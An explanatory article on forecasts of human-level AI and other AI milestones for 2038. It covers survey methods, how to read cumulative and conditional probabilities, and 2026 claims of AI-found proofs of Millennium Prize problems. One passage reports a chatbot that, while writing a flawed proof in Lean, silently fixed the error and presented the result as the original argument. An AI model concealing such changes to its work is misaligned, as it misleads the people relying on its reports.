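# Forecasts of AI capabilities for 2038, and how questions that far ahead are set

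## What does it mean to forecast AI for 2038?

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) for the late 2030s is a statement, usually with a probability attached, about what AI systems will be able to do by then, how many people will use them, or what effects their use will have. Policymakers regularly ask experts for such forecasts, and the answers differ widely. Leaders of AI companies have spoken of curing all disease and of whole classes of jobs disappearing, while sceptics expect a modest rise in productivity at most. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments), to collect numerical forecasts that can be checked against events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's first three rounds.

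At the end of 2026, the year 2038 is twelve years away, and almost nobody makes forecasts for that specific year. Forecasters prefer round dates. LEAP's questions are mainly about 2030 and 2040, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later round that returned to how AI will have affected society by 2040. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a probability for 2035 in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. Anyone who wants a figure for 2038 has to estimate it from forecasts for earlier and later years.

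Murphy and colleagues list the effects that experts expect by 2040 under the heading "near-term". Whether the word fits depends on the scale of the planning. LEAP also asks its panel whether AI will matter as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press, and fifteen years is short on that scale. It is a long time for somebody who has to forecast next year's models. For example, one careful forecast about AI in 2026, described further down, looked too low to its author after seven weeks. The date in a source is therefore more useful than the label "near-term", which doesn't show how sure anyone is.

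### Four things a forecast can be about

Two people can argue about "AI in 2038" while agreeing on the facts, because one is thinking of a laboratory result and the other of daily life. *Capability* is what a system does in a test. *Feasibility* is what somebody could build and run with the available techniques, whether or not anyone does. *Adoption* is how many people or firms use the system, and *impact* is how that use affects health, wages, safety or anything else. Murphy and colleagues sort their questions into capabilities, adoption and impact. Feasibility is a separate category here because some surveys ask only whether machines *could* be built to do every job, and that could be possible before any employer uses them.

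Driverless cars show how far apart in time the four can be. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions a bet on the future of autonomous vehicles that he made with a friend in 2010 and that came due in March 2026. A car that completes a test course with nobody at the wheel demonstrates a capability, but that is little evidence about whether a company could run a taxi service with it. The robotaxi company Waymo has offered fully autonomous rides in San Francisco since 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). So a driverless taxi was feasible by 2022 at the latest, twelve years after Lee made his bet, which is as long as the time from 2026 to 2038.

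Adoption came later and is still under way. Waymo reached Los Angeles in 2024 and now operates in 15 US cities. Its paid rides grew from a low base of about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. The median LEAP expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and ride-hailing is only a small part of all driving.

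The impact so far is local and mixed. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo taxis tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025 as the fleet grew. However, the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023, and about 80% of the crashes reported in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injury. In San Diego, officials want more say over where the cars may go, and drivers complain that robotaxis occupy public charging stations. There would have to be far more robotaxis to change road deaths or drivers' employment nationally. Two people asked in 2010 when cars would drive themselves could have answered "2022" and "not before the 2030s", and both could turn out right.

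The four do not always arrive in that order or so far apart. A machine-made proof of a famous conjecture changes mathematics as soon as mathematicians accept it, without needing millions of users. But the gap between tests and the world already shows in forecasters' results. *The future of AI*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists a review by Anson Ho of predictions for 2025, which found that they were mostly right about benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a score) and had mixed success with real-world impacts.

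### Reading 2038 off a curve

Forecasters rarely answer "when?" with a single year. They spread their belief over many years, and an invented case is the easiest way to see how. Suppose a forecaster considers the first household robot that can clean any ordinary flat without help, and gives these probabilities that it will be on sale by the end of each year:

| By the end of | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2100 |
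|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |

A row like this is a *cumulative distribution*. Its values never fall from one date to the next, because a robot that has gone on sale by 2036 has also gone on sale by 2040. Subtracting an earlier entry from a later one gives the chance that the event happens between those dates, which is 25% for 2034 to 2040. The last entry is 90%, and the other 10% is the chance that the event happens after 2100 or never.

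The *median* is the year at which the curve reaches 50%, here 2040. The *quartiles* are the years at which it reaches 25% and 75%, here 2033 and 2060. A straight line between the entries for 2036 and 2040 gives a 45% chance by 2038. Someone who hears only "household robot expected in 2040" could take that as a no for 2038, although the forecaster thinks the chances are nearly even. The median alone doesn't determine the probability for 2038, because a second forecaster with the same median but quartiles of 2039 and 2042 would put it at 25% at most.

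The same terms apply to forecasts of amounts at a fixed date. In Murphy and colleagues' survey, the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a 25th percentile of 9%, which means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. The "median expert" here is the middle answer in the panel. Experts also differ from one another, and a chart may show this as a band from the panel's lower quartile to its upper quartile. The band shows how much the experts' central guesses differ, and Murphy and colleagues warn that it is not a confidence interval. Every expert could be deeply unsure even if their medians were close together.

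Real sources seldom publish a whole probability curve, so a 2038 figure read from them is less precise. They can still set limits on it, because a cumulative probability never falls as the date gets later. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, at more than 50% by 2035. Anyone who accepts that must also put the chance by 2038 at more than 50%. A probability by 2040 sets an upper limit on the probability by 2038. The lower and upper limits can be combined only if they concern the same event and come from the same people, which is seldom the case for AI forecasts.

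There is no such rule for amounts, so the reader has to assume a path between two dates. The median LEAP expert expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, and 30% by 2040. A straight line gives 27% for 2038, while growth at a constant yearly rate gives 26%. The choice of path makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference for a quantity that grows a thousandfold in a decade.

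A *conditional forecast* holds only if some stated condition is met. Suppose the robot forecaster sees a 30% chance that governments deliberately slow AI down, and gives the robot a 60% chance by 2038 without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall figure is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%,

the same number as before. Someone who quotes the 60% and drops the condition has overstated the forecast by a third. Even a harmless-looking condition shifts the result. If the question is when the robot will arrive, *given* that it arrives before 2100, every entry in the row has to be divided by 0.9, and the median moves from 2040 to 2038.

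Surveys can also set conditions in order to compare people's forecasts under each one. In the ninth LEAP round, held in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability of various harms under specified scenarios of AI progress. The difference between a person's answers for two scenarios at least partly reflects how much risk they attribute to rapid progress itself.

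### Three ways to a forecast

The most direct method of forecasting is to ask people, usually many of them, and combine their probabilities. A second is to find a quantity that has grown regularly and extend the trend. The third is to build a model by writing down what drives progress and how the drivers affect one another, then calculating the result.

People give a probability only if they are asked for one. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) at Elon University canvassed technology experts in late 2023 about AI and the year 2040. It asked whether the impact on various areas of life would be more positive or more negative, and invited written answers about gains and losses. The replies describe hopes and fears, but they can't be turned into a probability for 2038. LEAP's questions, by contrast, come with resolution criteria, which are written rules for what evidence will settle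 them.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 extended a trend and then adjusted the result by judgement. She used the *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks a new model measured about 12 hours. That was still below her 20th percentile, but ten months remained, and she now thought the forecast much too conservative. She also did not take the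 12 hours literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Extrapolating a trend is less reliable over twelve years than over one. 80,000 Hours argues that investment in computing power and research staff cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030, and that by then AI will either be sustaining its own progress or slowing down. If that is right, the trends now being extrapolated will end about eight years before 2038. Benchmarks are another obstacle. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast how the AI of 2035 will score on benchmarks, because nobody has yet built any hard enough to challenge it.

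Models can in principle forecast beyond the point where a trend changes, but their forecasts depend on what their builders include. In a July 2026 report that Epoch AI lists, Phil Trammell argues that models of runaway AI progress omit a parameter for how well millions of automated researchers could divide up their work and combine the results. If they do this badly, progress stays capped however many of them there are.

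### Where AI stands in late 2026

Any forecast for 2038 starts from systems that are very strong on some tasks and unreliable on others. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Progress is fastest where a program can check the answer. In September an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, little more than a year after that tier's release. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Judgement lags behind, and when METR had models design new evaluations,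 its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, working alone, completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such internal data as evidence that test-based charts greatly overstate what AI does in real work. METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI itself. METR's plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), and outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the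 key evidence.

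## How likely do forecasters think human-level AI is by 2038?

Some forecasters have already changed their dates in response to METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project is a small group that regularly forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Until this autumn Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyone in the group now thinks such AI will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down.

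Most other forecasters are more cautious. They put the probability of something like human-level AI by the end of 2038 at anywhere from about 20% to more than 75%. The table below compares the main forecasts. AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) covers published AI researchers. The figures for its latest round come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Samotsvety (2023) is a team of forecasters with a record on short-range questions. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, and AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects medians from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Only AI Digest has a published figure for the end of 2038, so the other entries in the last column are limits or straight-line estimates.

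| Source | Who answered, and when | What they forecast | Published dates | By the end of 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Just under 20% (arithmetic) |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | Under 40% (arithmetic) |
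| Portfolio (ESPAI) | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 50% by 2042 | Under 50%, perhaps 43% (arithmetic) |
| Portfolio (ESPAI) | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (FAOL) | 50% by 2098 | Under 50%, probably far under |
| Samotsvety | Eight forecasters, January 2023 | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050 | 45% (arithmetic) |
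| 80,000 Hours | One author, October 2026 | AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | Over 50% by 2035 | Over 50% (arithmetic) |
| AI Digest | Metaculus and Manifold users, June 2026 | "AGI", without a definition | 49% before 2030, 68% before 2035, 77% before 2040 | 76% (published) |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030; range March 2028 to October 2036 | Over 75%, if the range shows quartiles (arithmetic) |
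| Lifland and colleagues | The authors, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks, given no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | At least 35–65% (arithmetic) |

Definitions explain only some of this spread. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually everything. That requires more ability than LEAP's AGI, which has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Yet they give their milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts give theirs about 20% by 2039. Part of the gap comes from the condition of no slowdown, the requirement that the LEAP panel agree AGI has arrived, and the six months of news between the two forecasts. The rest comes from disagreement about how AI will develop.

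### The LEAP panel and its 20%

Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult: top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, key technical staff at the leading AI companies, and influential policy specialists. The first three rounds, in 2025, included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the general public. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The others had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site mostly about geopolitics.

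Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and gave written reasons averaging 92 words. That is more care than busy people give most surveys, but still not much time for forecasts that may reach decades ahead. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers could explain why the public expected slower progress than the experts. They compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress.

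The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see whether they change their minds. In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which level 8 means a technology comparable to electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, mean answers rose slightly over nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

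The AGI question in that round came in two steps. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert's answer was 80%. They then said when they would expect this to happen if it does happen before 2100. The experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A forecast for 2039 without the "if" requires a multiplication:

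0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20%.

The same adjustment lowers the 50% for 2050 to 40% and the 75% for 2065 to 60%. A straight line between those two points puts the experts' even odds at about 2057. Someone who reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" has left out a condition, and accounting for it makes the date about seven years later.

The multiplication is correct for one person's two answers. It is only a rough guide when the two numbers are medians of a group, because the expert in the middle on the first question need not be in the middle on the second. Three invented experts are enough to show the problem:

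| | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if before 2100 | By 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert B | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Expert C | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 20% again, but none of the three experts believes the chance is 20%. Their median forecast for 2039 is 16% and their average is 29%. Expert C raises the average by being the most confident both that AGI will come and that it will come soon, a combination that is probably common in real panels too. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's own answers together, then take the median of the products.

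If 2039 is the median of the dates by which individual experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving, then at least half of them put the chance by the end of 2038 at 25% or less. Those estimates assume that AGI arrives this century, and dropping that assumption could only lower them.

All these percentages concern what a panel will agree on, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. Experts estimated, on average, that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress by 2030, but the institute's working paper of November 2025 reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question does ask for a probability, so the 80% can be reported as one. But a system might meet the definition years before a panel agrees that it does.

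The experts may also have been too cautious in the short run. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours. One software benchmark is weak evidence of when AI will outperform professionals in every desk-based occupation, but panellists who learned of that result would have had a reason to forecast earlier dates.

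### What published AI researchers expect

AI Impacts surveys a much larger group, selected by publication record. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They gave even odds of HLMI by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so most of the 19-year shift came between 2022 and 2023. When asked about automating every occupation, respondents in the latest round gave a date of 2098, and AI Impacts is unsure why the two answers differ so much.

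Portfolio gives no other point on the HLMI curve, but the 2023 round allows an estimate for 2038. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives that round's HLMI curve as 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives 33% by 2038. If the whole curve then moved five years earlier, as its midpoint did, the probability for 2038 is now what it previously was for 2043, about 43%. This is a guess, because the curve could also have become steeper or flatter.

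*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, puts the chance that every occupation will be automated at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. So the probability by 2038 was only slightly above 10% in that round, compared with a third for HLMI. A journalist could have taken either figure as the view of AI researchers.

The latest answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and they predate nearly all the systems that have since changed other forecasters' minds. Leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts gets its addresses, so the survey probably underrepresents their staff, who tend to forecast early dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of researchers may also attract people who are optimistic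 about their own field. These biases push the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a newer but small survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. It found that 22.3% think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which adds up to 66% by the autumn of 2031. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. The definition was also easier to meet than HLMI, since a system would only have to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. More than half of the researchers said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon or believe that it has already happened.

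### Open platforms and a small team

Forecasters on open platforms give the highest probabilities of any large group. In a copy of its question list from 26 October 2026, Metaculus listed 8 November 2030 as the date of the first general AI system, with an unlabelled range from March 2028 to October 2036. If the range runs from the lower to the upper quartile, the community gives a 75% chance that such a system will arrive by the end of October 2036, and a higher chance that it will arrive by the end of 2038. For a "weakly general" system, the date is September 2027 and the range begins on 23 September 2026, a month before the list was copied. Some forecasters may think that an existing system will turn out to qualify.

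AI Digest's 76% is the only published number for exactly this date, but it is weaker evidence than its precision suggests. The page doesn't define AGI or give the source market for each entry. The series also rises unevenly, from 68% before 2035 to 74% before 2036, and then by only two points over the next three years. A single forecaster would be unlikely to produce that jump, so the series may combine separate questions answered by different crowds.

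Samotsvety's forecast is the oldest in the table, made in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. The team was forecasting an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly knowledgeable human with access to experts. A straight line between the team's 31% for 2030 and its 50% for 2041 gives 45% for 2038. Samotsvety also published each member's answers, so the same calculation can be done for each person, which LEAP's summary doesn't allow. The eight resulting probabilities for 2038 range from about 31% to about 56%, with an average of 46%.

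Here the two methods agree closely, but the choice of average matters more for the date. The team's 2041 is a mean, and two late answers, 2050 and 2060, raise it. The median of the eight dates is 2038.

Neither Samotsvety nor the LEAP superforecasters have shown that they can forecast this far ahead. Samotsvety says its record comes mostly from questions that were settled within twelve months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that Samotsvety's members were selected partly by interest in AI, which was less true of superforecasters. That could be one reason Samotsvety gave a higher probability in 2023 than the LEAP superforecasters did in 2026.

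### Why some people expect it early and others late

The heads of the AI companies give the earliest dates. 80,000 Hours collects their recent statements. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that, if the current exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. In June Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said of AGI, "We're only a few years out now," and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are, like, in the singularity now." They know more than outsiders about the next generation of models, but they seldom define what they are predicting, and they raise money on the strength of such expectations.

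Evidence from inside the companies gives the early view some support that doesn't rely on anyone's prediction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that the companies are close to having their own models carry out AI research, including writing most of the code and filtering training data. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged as of November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures come from the companies themselves and concern how research is carried out. A company could automate nearly all of that work while people still decided what was worth trying. If AI takes over those decisions too, each improvement could speed up the next, which is the main reason Lifland and colleagues expect events to move so quickly after 2027.

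A forecaster can reach an early date without assuming any such feedback. 80,000 Hours extrapolates the trend in the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success, and it reaches about a month in 2028. Its second estimate extrapolates revenue from frontier AI, which is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually for four years. Another four years at that rate would bring revenue to roughly $10 trillion around 2030, and AI that earned that much would presumably be doing most of the work that people now do remotely. One advantage of using revenue is that satisfying customers is harder than scoring well on benchmarks. But the estimate assumes a hundredfold increase, which could happen only if AI became able to do most of that work.

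In what 80,000 Hours considers the strongest argument for later dates, AI does become superhuman at mathematics, coding and other tasks with a clear right answer. It learns these through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each attempt and training strengthens whatever led to success. But much of a typical professional's work can't be checked this way. An engineer has to find out what a client needs, or coordinate with colleagues over months, and nobody can score the result in seconds. If coding is half of the engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before, so overall productivity has not quite doubled. On this view, once AI has automated everything that can be checked, revenue levels off, then investment does too, and progress slows before AI can do the rest of the work.

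Other obstacles could add to the delay. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI cannot learn most jobs until it can keep learning after training and learn from far fewer examples, which may require a breakthrough. Some skills may depend on years of data from real workplaces. Strict regulation or a war over Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are made, could hold up the largest training runs. 80,000 Hours thinks most such bottlenecks can eventually be overcome but could delay AGI until the late 2030s. Someone who expects several of them, one after another, could easily arrive at the LEAP experts' dates.

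Some well-known sceptics have become less sceptical. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a persistent critic of language models, now expects AGI in "several years", according to 80,000 Hours. In 2022 he had said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but within months a model could correctly answer a question about this. Karpathy's change of mind is weaker evidence for early AGI than it looks, because it was about coding, where rapid gains are also compatible with AGI arriving late. Others still expect a long wait. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that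 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away.

The evidence is mixed on whether the split reflects where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Murphy and colleagues, whose panel was much larger, found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. The two findings are compatible if the divide is specific to explosive growth, or if it separates the few leading laboratories from the rest of industry.

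Opinions on explosive growth vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. That estimate rose to only 18% for scenarios in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects.

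These arguments also lead to different views of 2038. If the present growth in investment and research staff does end around 2030, as 80,000 Hours argues, the most likely years for AGI are close, and a forecaster who has seen 2035 pass without it should think it unlikely to arrive in the next three. The LEAP experts' forecasts put the most likely period later, starting just after 2038. Assuming that AGI comes before 2100, they give it a 25% chance of arriving in the roughly thirteen years up to 2039 and another 25% in the eleven years after that.

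### How quickly the dates move

Forecasters have revised their dates several times in two years, in both directions. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), more people expected AGI early after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, but in the second half of 2025 expectations shifted to later dates than before. FutureSearch (2026) followed named forecasters and found that most moved later during 2025, while everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved earlier. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier. METR then published a report from which Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even under their most aggressive model, that pace had less than a 4% chance for November.

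Such revisions change some forecasters' answers about 2038 more than others. Someone whose median moves from 2032 to 2030 was already fairly confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2038, and remains so. For a forecaster with a median around 2040, moving it three or four years earlier can turn "probably not by 2038" into "probably", without much change in how that person thinks about AI. The published AI researchers were in roughly that position when they last answered, so the age of their answers is a serious weakness.

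Official bodies have so far avoided forecasting such distant dates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD that does not represent the organisation's official position, describes four scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls and AI stays at about its late-2025 level. In the second, progress slows and AI handles well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace and AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates and AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work. The authors consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities. Their evidence ends in October 2025, so a stall that began now would leave AI at a higher level than in their first scenario.

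## What do they expect in mathematics, medicine, driving, work and energy?

The LEAP panel has also forecast developments much narrower than AGI, and several of its questions extend to 2040. The table gives experts' answers from the first three rounds, in 2025, as Murphy and colleagues report them. Single figures are panel medians.

| Question | Starting level | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to? | One solved, without AI | 60% chance by 2040; a quarter of experts under 30%, a quarter over 81% |
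| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from drugs discovered with AI | – | In 2040, a quarter of experts under 10%, a quarter over 50% |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | – | 20% in 2030 |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% in late 2024 | 18% in 2030 |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% | 7% in 2030, 12% in 2040 |
| Adults who use AI daily for companionship or emotional support | 6% | 15% in 2030, 30% in 2040 |

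Experts disagree widely on many of these questions. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. A policymaker who consulted only one expert would therefore see about half of the variation, even if that expert were candid about their uncertainty.

### A mathematical milestone forecast for 2040

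The first forecast in the table has very probably come true already. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. If the yearly chance is constant from 2026 to 2040, the median expert's 60% implies about 6% a year, and even an expert's forecast of 81% implies only about 10% for 2026. Published AI researchers expected a longer wait, with a median date of about 2054 for a comparable milestone in AI Impacts' 2024 survey.

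In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the other six problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody had known whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out, but the flow might still develop a *singularity*, in which speeds grow without limit within a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can develop a singularity.

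OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D. In the solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up until its velocity becomes infinite, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, and they had a proof 88 hours after the first agent started. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's price for its best public model.

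The main evidence that the result is correct comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra translated the argument into Lean and checked it in another 17 hours. Mathematicians told NPR they believe the result because the Lean code compiles, but they have learned very little from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans".

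Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to make sure that this statement matches the real problem. A successful check also doesn't show that the written paper is right, because the code may contain a different proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

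Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 and so is weaker. For another estimate, both the bound and the argument behind it differ. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But the paper still needs ordinary peer review, and other mathematicians would have to learn from it rather than from the code.

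As of early December 2026, the official status of the Navier-Stokes problem remains open. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled", and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December still refers to "claims". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, says people have not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a claimant must publish in an approved academic outlet, then wait at least two years while the solution withstands scrutiny and wins broad acceptance. A forecaster who used the prize as the test would therefore have no answer before late 2028.

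The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and its proof gives a firmer "yes" to the LEAP question. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he says he does not yet fully understand. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

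On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. This claim is much less secure for now because it depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it.

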